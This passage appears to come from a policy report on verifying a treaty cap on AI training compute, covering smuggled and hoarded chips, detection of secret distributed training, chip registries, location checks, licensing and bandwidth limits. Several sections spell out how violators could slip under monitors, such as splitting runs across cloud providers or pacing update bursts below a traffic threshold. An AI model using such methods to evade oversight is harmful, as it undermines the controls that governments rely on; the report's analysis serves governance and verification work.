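| Speed in 16-bit numbers | 990 trillion FLOP/s | about 420 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes, high-bandwidth | 32 gigabytes, ordinary graphics memory |
| Speed of the memory | 3.4 terabytes per second | 1.8 terabytes per second |
| Link to neighbouring chips | 900 gigabytes per second | about 128 gigabytes per second, through the motherboard |

The gaming card has about two-fifths of the H100's speed and memory but no fast link to other cards. A large model has to be split across many cards, so gaming cards spend more of their time than H100s waiting for data from one another.

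It would take 38 of these cards to exceed 16 H100-equivalents. A household with one or two gaming computers has far fewer, but an internet café or an animation studio could have that many. Whether it would have to register depends on the definition of an AI chip, which MIRI's draft leaves to an annex. Scher and colleagues say that inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Gaming cards have these circuits but no high-bandwidth memory, which is the only kind MIRI's memory limit covers, so the limit would not count them.

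Ordinary owners would be affected if the threshold had to fall. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the equivalent of MIRI's threshold would fall to just under 2 H100-equivalents after two years, and a hobbyist with five RTX 5090s would exceed it. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to 60-fold a year. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong even if they could.

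Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, but most are much weaker than the RTX 5090, and a count of cards would not show how much training they could do. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, treat the number of capable chips outside large data centres as an open question. Their best comparison is the protein-simulation project Folding@home, which had about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million ordinary processors at its peak. The graphics cards supplied about 94 per cent of the project's computing speed, but Kryś and colleagues warn against treating that speed as training capacity. They call for an estimate that covers both consumer cards and data-centre chips in small and medium clusters.

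If 280,000 people each ran an RTX 5090 for a year at 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform roughly 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than Aguirre's cap allows. But Folding@home's cards averaged only about 8 trillion operations per second, around a fiftieth of the RTX 5090's 16-bit speed, though the number formats differ. Volunteers also switch their computers off, and cards joined by home connections would not reach 40 per cent. The volunteer run that Pluralis organised in 2025 attracted about 1,700 cards, less than 1 per cent of Folding@home's total. The realistic pool today is therefore probably thousands of times smaller than the theoretical one, but its size depends on how many people want to take part, which a registration rule would not reveal.

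### Smuggled chips

The best evidence on chips missing from official records comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese buyers have obtained many through middlemen. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

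Epoch reached this figure from two directions:

- It added up alleged cases of diversion and discounted them, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody detected. This gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.
- It multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, and adjusted for deals that bypass those sellers. This gives about 700,000.

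The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all diversion, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. It allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

The alleged cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100-equivalents, through a company that passed them on. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch considers it possible that none of the missing 50,000 reached China. Among the smallest cases is a college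 student who carried six A100s.

Other estimates roughly agree, though they share much of the same evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024 (range 20,000 to 800,000). An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, used that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch also used part of the CNAS method. As a separate check, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers claimed enough stock to imply about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without collecting information about chip customers.

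Barnett points out that smuggled chips lack the formal records that investigators would normally follow. But many are probably in ordinary Chinese data centres, and China's government could find them if it wanted to. Selling controlled chips is not a crime there and sellers advertise openly, so if China enforced a treaty in good faith, the police could start with the sellers. If other states doubted China's good faith, they would have to accept that its undeclared stock might be 300,000 H100-equivalents or more than a million, either of which is enough for training runs far above any proposed cap.

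### Hoarding before a ban

Barnett notes that a government expecting a ban has a reason to buy chips and hide them before it takes effect. It could do so during negotiations, and the purchases would be legal until the treaty started. Companies would have the same incentive. At Rahman's price of about $50,000 for an H100 with its share of the server and network, the 80 chips needed to perform 10^24 FLOP in a year cost $4 million. The 80,000 needed for Aguirre's cap cost $4 billion, which only a state or a very large company could spend in secret. A ban would also make unrecorded chips more valuable. Smuggled chips may already sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

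Under MIRI's proposal, governments would track clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and gather intelligence on one another before the agreement starts. Once it is in force, its executive council could limit annual chip production so that nobody builds up a surplus. These measures would not deal with a small hoard bought before the tracking began.

Chips at military sites are the hardest to count. States may refuse to let the chips in their sensitive data centres be counted, and Barnett notes that even a government with nothing to hide would then struggle to prove it. MIRI's draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relies more on automated monitoring there. Governments may not sign anything stricter, but inspections would then be lightest where a state could most easily hide a large cluster. Scher and colleagues think that large, secret state-run AI facilities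 probably do not exist yet.

Hidden chips would eventually wear out. Epoch assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years, though the figure is disputed. That range reflects use by companies, which also replace working chips when better ones appear. A hoarder under a ban would not have that reason to replace chips and might run them for much longer. But without spare parts or a manufacturer's support, a broken chip might stay broken. MIRI's draft would prohibit unauthorised sales of parts to prevent repairs, and governments might buy broken chips to keep them from repairers.

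Suppose a fifth of the hoard's remaining chips failed each year and nobody repaired them. Over five years, the hoard would still do as much work as it could have done in 3.4 years with no failures. After ten years, about a tenth of the chips would be left. If no new chips were diverted from factories, the danger would therefore be greatest in the first few years, and a treaty meant to last for decades could outlast the hoards that existed when it began.

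### How MIRI would find the chips that already exist

In MIRI's draft, each government has to find the clusters on its own territory, and other governments have to be confident that it has not overlooked or hidden any. The search starts with the largest clusters. The table compares the search timetable with the time a cluster of each size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, using MIRI's assumption of 8-bit training at half speed.

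| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline | Time for a cluster at the lower limit to reach 10^24 FLOP | Main steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Inspectors move in; chips usually stay where they are |
| Above 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Officials question server sellers and builders, and inspect suspicious sites |
| Above 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Owners move clusters of under 1,000 into secure facilities |
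| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years | Police and officials trace the remaining clusters |

The deadlines closely match the time a single undeclared cluster would need to break the cap. But the post-training limit is ten times lower, so a cluster of 100 chips could pass 10^23 FLOP in 12 days, almost three months before its deadline. Several clusters working together would also break the cap before their deadlines.

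Owners could keep their chips, which would be held at the secure site, and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Governments could also buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperate. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public use, with compensation. Each state would give the treaty's technical body a register of its chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

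The register would probably be very complete for large clusters, since satellites, power use and sales records all point to the same sites. For clusters of 100 chips or fewer, Scher and colleagues rate sales records as only somewhat useful to domestic authorities. They put more weight on mandatory reporting, compensation, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. The first two depend on owners coming forward, and the others mostly catch people who are still buying or selling. Somebody who bought 80 chips years ago and leaves them in a warehouse would be hard to find by any of these methods.

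Inspectors could also take the number of chips that factories had shipped, subtract those in the register and those whose destruction officials had certified, and look for the rest. The draft counts a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, but owners who threw chips away before the treaty have no certificates. If those chips made up 1 per cent of the stock, inspectors would be looking for 200,000 H100-equivalents that no longer existed, and could not tell them from hidden ones. Such gaps can be large. Nvidia knew what Megaspeed had imported and could examine its sites, yet it could not account for more than a third of the chips.

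Scher and colleagues cite arms control as evidence that inventories can work. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their strategic weapons were, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. States have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention and verifiably destroyed most of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

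These examples support the plan's provisions for declared sites, but they are weaker evidence for those covering undeclared ones. START I limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers, which are large and few, whereas millions of chips have been sold commercially and each one fits in a box. Iraq is less encouraging. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had a mandate to oversee the destruction of its weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq's failure to comply led to American and British bombing in 1998.

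Scher and colleagues also mention the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not cover underground nuclear tests because they were too hard to detect. They cite it in support of registering chips in stages, but it could also justify never registering the smallest clusters. A chip treaty on that model might exempt clusters below about 100 H100-equivalents, which MIRI thinks may be quite difficult to find. A cluster just under that size could perform 10^24 FLOP in about four months.

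## What could reveal a secret training run spread over many sites?

An insider or a purchase record is more likely to reveal a secret multi-site run than any sensor. Satellite images and electricity records can pick out a site with about 10,000 H100s, but a cluster of 16, the largest that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered, draws only about as much power as two home electric-car chargers. Tip-offs and financial investigations don't depend on a site's size, and they work better when a run has more sites because more people know about it. They are weakest against a run that needs only two clusters and a few trusted people. There seems to be no published test of any of these methods on a real multi-site run.

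### Satellite and thermal images

Cooling equipment is the main thing that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings when seen from above. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how this clue fades as a site shrinks, counting about 1 kilowatt for each H100:

- With 10,000 H100s, a site needs large cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building itself might cover just 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so it would look odd.
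- With 1,000, it can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- With 100, it fits in a 12-metre container and needs only the kind of packaged air conditioner that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings already have.

In the one public test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Even the smallest of the four used about 30 times as much power as 16 H100s. Four misses are not much evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also think a determined state might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

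Infrared images show heat rather than equipment. A data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates both kinds of image as usable within a year, but says they will probably be poor at distinguishing AI data centres from other data centres, and perhaps from industrial buildings.

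*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that thermal detection would probably miss submerged data centres except in very shallow or calm water. But it considers a data centre easier to hide in an ordinary industrial building, because construction at sea would be conspicuous.

Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but only of the outside of a building, and a state can refuse them entry to its airspace. Instruments that detect vibration or noise must be near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but are not practical for searching a whole country.

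### Electricity records

AI chips in steady use draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utilities already meter power use, so a regulator could ask them which customers have large, flat loads. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, cold stores and telephone exchanges also have flat loads.

The number of sites that could be hiding a cluster rises quickly as its electrical load gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts, the load of about 100 H100s. A hidden cluster with a 100-kilowatt load also resembles shops, warehouses and other mid-sized businesses, of which the United States alone has millions. Koopmanschap and Barten did not analyse a cluster of 16 H100s, which would have a load of about 16 kilowatts.

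Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, found no published study that measures how many innocent customers such a search would flag. Even a very accurate test that wrongly flagged one customer in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads among a million customers, while a run that breaks MIRI's cap might have only two sites. Combining the search with satellite images would help investigators a lot in narrowing the list for a 10-megawatt site, but neither source would help them narrow it for a 16-kilowatt site.

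Power monitoring also needs the utility's help, which a foreign inspector can hardly count on if the government is hiding the site.

### Classifiers and internet traffic

A company that rents out chips can measure much more than a utility can. It can record how busy the chips and their memory are, how much data passes between machines, and how much power they use. Software can then classify each job as AI training or something else. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on records from MIT's Supercloud computing system recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs.

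That figure comes from a cooperative setting, where users had no reason to disguise their work. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against people who do, and accuracy falls when a run is split across providers. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, a classifier would mislabel 500 of every 10,000 jobs. The bigger limitation for small clusters is that someone has to take the measurements. The violator in Rahman's simulation owns the chips, so no provider would see the work.

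Spreading a training run over many sites adds only one physical signal, the updates that pass between sites over the internet. Rahman rates monitoring this traffic as a very weak detection method, because the data is encrypted and the volume is small enough to pass for ordinary use. He says more research is needed to find out whether any method would work, but expects evaders to keep the advantage.

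### Runs split across cloud providers

Someone who rents chips could divide a large run into jobs that each fall below a reporting threshold, and place them with different accounts or companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, a paper for the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), consider three forms of this:

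1. Sequential: each job continues training the model where the previous one stopped.
2. Disaggregated: several accounts train copies of the model at the same time and exchange updates.
3. Masked: a training job imitates something else, such as a weather simulation or the running of a finished model.

Their proposal has two steps. First, the provider compares each job with thresholds for total operations, speed and bandwidth between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three or if the customer declares it to be training. Any other job that exceeds one or two counts as "potentially training". The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal one, since the aim is to catch the pieces of a run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest 10^24.

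In the second step, a program adds up the computation in each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that follow one another, jobs that run side by side and exchange more than a set amount of data, and mixtures of the two. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is too high, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

Seferis and Fist argue that masking cannot hide a training run from measurements of total activity, because a customer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the operations that training requires. Fake activity can therefore only raise the measured totals.

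The second step works only if someone can see all of a customer's jobs. Providers would therefore have to check who their customers are and report large jobs to one another or to a central body, possibly using coded identifiers instead of names to protect privacy. Seferis and Fist say providers already collect most of the data, largely to run their own systems, and that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, so the number of parties is manageable. They see politics as the main obstacle, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common procedure. Ansari points to the same weakness, noting that a customer refused by one provider can divide the work among others, including some abroad.

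Seferis and Fist expect the method to fail if the copies of a model could train almost independently, because the jobs would then exchange hardly any data that could link them. They doubt that current training methods come close to this, since even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave a large and regular flow of data.

The earlier DeepSeek-V3 example supports this, up to a point. With 500 local steps and 4-bit updates, each node would still upload about 160 terabytes during the run. But that is 4,000 times less than ordinary training needs, and Seferis and Fist would set the data threshold only a "few orders of magnitude" below the ordinary amount. A threshold 1,000 times lower would miss the run, and one 10,000 times lower would catch it. The tests of low-communication training they discuss used models of up to 1 billion parameters on four servers, so they would now have to take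 Covenant-72B into account when setting the threshold.

A low cap could also cause many more false alarms. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and they would set the speed threshold so that any run below it takes at least three or four years. For 10^26 FLOP over three years, the threshold equals roughly 500 to 1,100 H100s at full speed, depending on the number format. For MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, it equals 5 to 11. Seferis and Fist are willing to accept false alarms because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but far more customers can afford to rent ten chips.

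The paper also reports no experiments. Nobody has run the two algorithms on a provider's records, and Seferis and Fist note that the public data sets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training.

### Whistleblowers

Every additional site needs somebody to buy the equipment, install it, pay the rent and repair what breaks. Rahman argues that this makes a distributed run easier to expose than a secret data centre with a small, loyal staff. A simple model shows how quickly the risk grows. If each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting the project, the chance that nobody does is:

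(1 − p)^n

If p, each person's chance of talking, is 1 per cent, a group of 5 keeps the secret 95 per cent of the time, a group of 100 does so 37 per cent of the time, and a group of 300 only 5 per cent. Real people are not independent, since a careful organiser picks those least likely to talk. But the formula shows why whistleblowing is a strong defence against a run with thousands of sites and a weak one against a run with two.

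Frontier developers have large teams, so many people could witness a secret training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the people credited in the papers on several models. GPT-4 had 287 contributors, Llama 3 had 529 and Gemini had 1,254, and those lists probably leave out many builders and technicians. A project at MIRI's cap would need far fewer people. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some of the engineering, which would further reduce the number of possible witnesses. In a footnote, they raise the idea of requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, though a violator could remove that training.

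Rewards might persuade more people to come forward. The usual model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. According to Rahman, it has recovered billions of dollars.

A bill in Congress, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would apply the same idea to chip smuggling. As *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports, the Senate has passed it and sent it to the House of Representatives. It would become law only if the House also passed it and the president signed it. Its main provisions are:

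- The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, would have to open a secure reporting platform within 120 days.
- Informants whose original information leads to a successful case would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected.
- The Bureau would have to start a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days.
- Employers could not dismiss or harass employees who lawfully report violations.

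The bill covers illegal exports, not how people use the chips. Rahman suggests a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs. Paying informants a share of the fine would work for a company that can pay one, but a volunteer network may have no owner to fine. A government could offer fixed rewards instead.

Rewards also have little effect inside another state's secret programme. Baker and colleagues therefore propose formal schemes, agreed by both sides, in which inspectors regularly meet employees in person, show them in confidence some of their employer's claims, and ask whether those claims are true. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Both methods start from a list of employees, which a state would not provide for a site it denies having.

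### Purchases and inspections

Investigators can also trace payments. Banks and police already look for payments split up to avoid detection, and Rahman thinks similar audits would expose someone buying chips for a distributed run. This is convincing for his larger runs, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. It is less convincing for the $1.6 million run that breaks MIRI's cap, since many legitimate businesses spend that much on computers.

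Smuggling cases also suggest that investigators can find large operations but may miss a small training run. Besides bringing the Supermicro case, American prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 who had allegedly routed chips through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the whistleblower bill, says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each. But Epoch AI assumes that most smuggling goes undetected, and a run at 10^24 FLOP needs a tiny fraction of the chips that one of these networks handled.

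If a site comes under suspicion, inspectors can visit it at short notice in a challenge inspection. There is a precedent in arms control, where the United States and Russia allowed each other 18 inspections of their nuclear facilities every year from 2011 to 2022. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready for use now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Eighteen visits a year is close to the 20 that *If Anyone Builds It* would allow, so inspectors would have to save their visits for good leads. Rahman argues for inspections because a single site can hold evidence that exposes the rest of the network. He adds that inspectors should visit all suspected sites at the same time, because newer training methods can continue after losing some nodes.

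### Rahman's ratings

Rahman rated six countermeasures by how well each would work if governments adopted it. The last two columns give the burden on people not running secret training and whether he recommends each measure.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
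| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration above 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are one author's judgements. He gives reasons but no scoring method, and the ratings are not based on any trial. He rates no measure "high" against states, which Scher and colleagues consider the more serious problem.

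Bandwidth limits rate "high" against private groups only assuming a government could impose them, which Rahman calls infeasible because there are too many broadband customers to audit. He rates whistleblower programmes "high" because a run spread over hundreds or thousands of sites would need many staff. For the two-cluster run in his results, "medium" or even "low" seems more accurate.

### Combining the methods

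Since every method has gaps, most proposals combine several. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, set out six layers of verification. Each is meant to show on its own whether a state is complying, so the system can still work if one fails. The right-hand column of the table covers how each layer would fare against small undeclared sites.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Use against small undeclared sites |
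|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that the chip keeps of its own work | Only for chips that have secure features; others might need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Only where inspectors have installed a tap |
| Analogue sensors | Measurements such as a chip's power use | Only where inspectors have installed a sensor |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who choose to report | Better with more sites and more staff |
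| Interviews | Contradictions or slips in what staff say | Only if inspectors know whom to interview |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Possible without the other state's cooperation |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections as supplements to the six layers because a state could get round them. They say that spreading training over many smaller clusters makes hidden sites harder to find this way. Satellite images and inspections can still make the layers more effective. For example, a state that built a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and the company's employees could reveal the project.

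Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared models were made as claimed, checking that those models follow the rules, accounting for all the work done in known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres, including large scattered collections of chips. Someone training on small secret sites only has to defeat the last of these. Taps and sensors help with that task mainly if inspectors have also tracked each chip from factory to owner.

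The six layers are designed to detect large violations, in which thousands of advanced chips run for several months at one site or many. MIRI's cap is much lower. Baker and colleagues warn that checking small-scale computing would require more precise methods and more intrusion into small clusters and even consumer hardware. They say outside sensors are best suited to cases where a small share of undeclared computation matters little. They also think relying on staff to talk is unlikely to be reliable when only a few people need to be involved.

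Combining detection methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each had a 50 per cent chance of missing a run, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But satellite images, thermal images and electricity records all miss a 16-chip cluster because it is small, so using all three adds little to using one. Whistleblowers and financial records add more, because they depend on the number of people involved and the size of the purchase. A run at 10^26 FLOP would involve thousands of potential witnesses and several billion dollars' worth of invoices. A run at 10^24 FLOP is small by all of these measures, so combining methods helps little.

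### Tests nobody has published

Most of these judgements come from reasoning about how each method ought to work. Several experiments would make them firmer:

- A red-team trial, in which one group runs a real training job over several small sites and another tries to find it. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes followed by red-teaming, perhaps through a public competition or by intelligence agencies. Two 16-chip clusters would be enough for a first trial, and the chips would be reusable.
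- A measurement of false alarms in power monitoring, using the records of a real utility that include some known AI clusters.
- A test of workload classifiers on customers who are trying to fool them.
- A trial of Seferis and Fist's method on the pooled records of at least two cloud providers, including a run deliberately split between them.
- A larger satellite study of sites below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten want to know whether combining methods could find smaller sites, or whether there is a size below which no method works.

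The red-team trial matters most because Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1 were public projects. Nobody had to look for them, so their success doesn't show how long a similar secret run would stay hidden.

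## What could chip registries and controls built into chips add?

Registries and controls built into chips could help governments track individual chips, which satellites and power records cannot do. They would be most useful against smuggled or hoarded chips and very large networks. They would help less with two lawful owners who quietly train a model together, because the controls closest to deployment show who has a chip and where it is, but not what it is computing. Controls that could limit what a chip computes are still at the research stage. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread, even if development began now. Most chips sold before then would lack them.

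### A registry for every chip

A chip registry would list each new AI chip as it left the factory, and owners would have to report when they sold or scrapped it. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium. Ansari thinks a registry would need engineering work but no new research, and would be easier to enforce because chipmaking is concentrated. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres, the class that includes modern AI chips. Someone could copy a serial number, so researchers have suggested identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences, like a fingerprint. Nobody has yet shown that this is secure enough.

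MIRI's draft does not require anyone to register a cluster of 16 H100s or fewer. A registry meant to help against training over the internet would have to track individual chips.

Rahman argues that a registry works especially well against distributed training because splitting a run over many sites wastes computation, so the violator needs more chips. This is true of big runs. In his simulation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 75,000 H100s in small clusters, compared with about 2,000 at a single site. But at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, it takes 32 chips in small clusters, compared with about 20 at a single site. A registry would record one buyer of 32 chips, or two companies buying 16 each, and neither would look unusual.

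Training methods that tolerate mixed hardware weaken a registry further, because a violator could use registered chips for part of a run and add older, unregistered ones to exceed the compute cap.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification lets inspectors test whether a chip is where the registry says it should be. The usual proposal works by timing a signal:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
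2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which proves which chip replied, and stops the clock.
4. Other servers do the same, and the chip must lie within the distance limits set by all of them.

Nothing travels faster than light, so each answer sets a limit:

greatest possible distance = answer time × speed of light ÷ 2

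A chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from a server in Kuala Lumpur, would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer. It could not pass for a chip in Kuala Lumpur unless somebody extracted its key and used the key in Malaysia.

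Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated location verification on H100s. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million in total over several years.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported second-hand in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. If someone moved ten clusters of 16 chips from different parts of a city into one building, the readings might hardly change.

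Rahman nevertheless expects location checks on a large enough share of chips to rule out distributed training altogether, because inspectors could trace the nodes and would be warned if many chips stopped responding. This seems too strong. Two firms that each kept 16 chips at their registered addresses would pass every check while jointly training a forbidden model. Chips also stop responding when they break. If 20 million chips lasted five years on average, about 11,000 would fail every day. Inspectors could pick out 32 hidden chips only if owners had to prove that each unresponsive chip was broken, as MIRI's draft would require.

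### Licences that expire

Under offline licensing, a chip would work at full speed only while it held a valid licence, signed by a regulator and renewed at intervals. In the version described by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, a chip whose licence has expired falls to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of Intel's processors after purchase, is a commercial precedent.

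On Rahman's assumptions, a cluster of 16 H100s running at 1 per cent speed would need about 250 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Smuggled chips would soon be nearly useless, and stockpiled chips would be useful only until their licences expired. Licences would also help against volunteer networks, because a regulator could refuse to renew them for chips that took part. But it would first have to identify those chips, and a volunteer with a valid licence looks like any other owner.

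Ansari describes a detailed design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each controlling a part the chip needs to work. Anyone removing the control would have to defeat a great many of these circuits. Each has about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Ansari suspects that each circuit would need more than 40,000 transistors once designers add protection against electrical tampering.

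### Counting operations on the chip

A meter that counted floating-point operations would measure the thing that a compute cap limits, however slow the links between chips. There are three main designs:

- The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, which a regulator could adapt. This is the cheapest option, but Nvidia built them for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined owner.
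- Petrie's small circuits could each hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. When it reached zero, the circuit would stop the logic it controlled.
- A separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case could watch everything that enters and leaves the AI chip, and erase its secret keys if someone opened the case. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

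A meter counts the work of one chip, but a cap applies to a whole training run. On Rahman's assumptions, an H100 performs about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in two years, a twentieth of MIRI's cap, so no single chip would look suspicious. To be sure that 1,000 volunteers with one H100 each could not reach 10^24 FLOP together, a regulator would have to stop every chip after about two weeks of work, which would make the chips useless for anything else.

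The count is therefore useful only with a record of what the operations were for. Ansari describes two ways to provide one. The guarantee processor could sign a statement of which model and data the chip had worked on. Or firmware could regularly save fingerprints of a model's weights during training, and inspectors could repeat short parts of the run to check the fingerprints. Either method could show that a chip had done only permitted work, which would be very useful against secret networks, but nobody has built a version of either for governance.

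### Limiting the links between chips

Other proposals limit how fast chips can exchange data. In the RAND version, called a "fixed set", chips in an approved group communicate at full speed but have only a slow link to everything outside the group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's request for comment led to a suggested limit of 1 gigabyte per second.

A fixed set with a limit of 1 gigabyte per second would not block the communication that DiLoCo depends on, although Rahman says that a fixed set would block it directly. That limit is 8 gigabits per second, 80 times the speed of the internet connections in his simulation and over 70 times the upload limit in the Covenant-72B run. It would stop someone from wiring many small groups of chips together in one building and training on them in the ordinary way, but it would have to be far lower to interfere with training over the internet.

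In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, published by MIRI, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) examined whether a much lower bandwidth limit could stop a data centre from training new models while letting it keep running existing ones. Nodes don't exchange gradients when a model is answering users, so they need much less bandwidth. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, they estimate that each node sends and receives about 260 gigabytes per second in ordinary training, while a 72-chip node answering questions needs about 1.4 megabytes per second.

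The test used two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100s, joined by a 100 gigabit link. A small program on each machine measured the traffic, and the system gave an alert when the traffic crossed a threshold. In this setup, a threshold of 1 megabyte per second separated the two kinds of work.

| Workload | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, two language models | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
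| DiLoCo training, exchanging after every 500 local steps | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, with nothing in between |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second |

DiLoCo cut the total data sent from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a burst that the system easily detected. Video generation stayed under the limit.

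A more careful violator would probably spread the bursts out. Covenant-72B's nodes trained alone for 20 minutes at a time, and its compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, which takes 33 minutes to send at 1 megabyte per second. Two such nodes could therefore stay within the limit by exchanging updates about every 35 minutes. They could also avoid the prototype's alert for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour by waiting about two hours. Longer gaps would make the model somewhat worse, and nobody has tried this. But the arithmetic suggests that the DiLoCo result holds only for the simple version that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested. They call it a naive attempt and say they do not know whether a dangerous training run could work with much less traffic.

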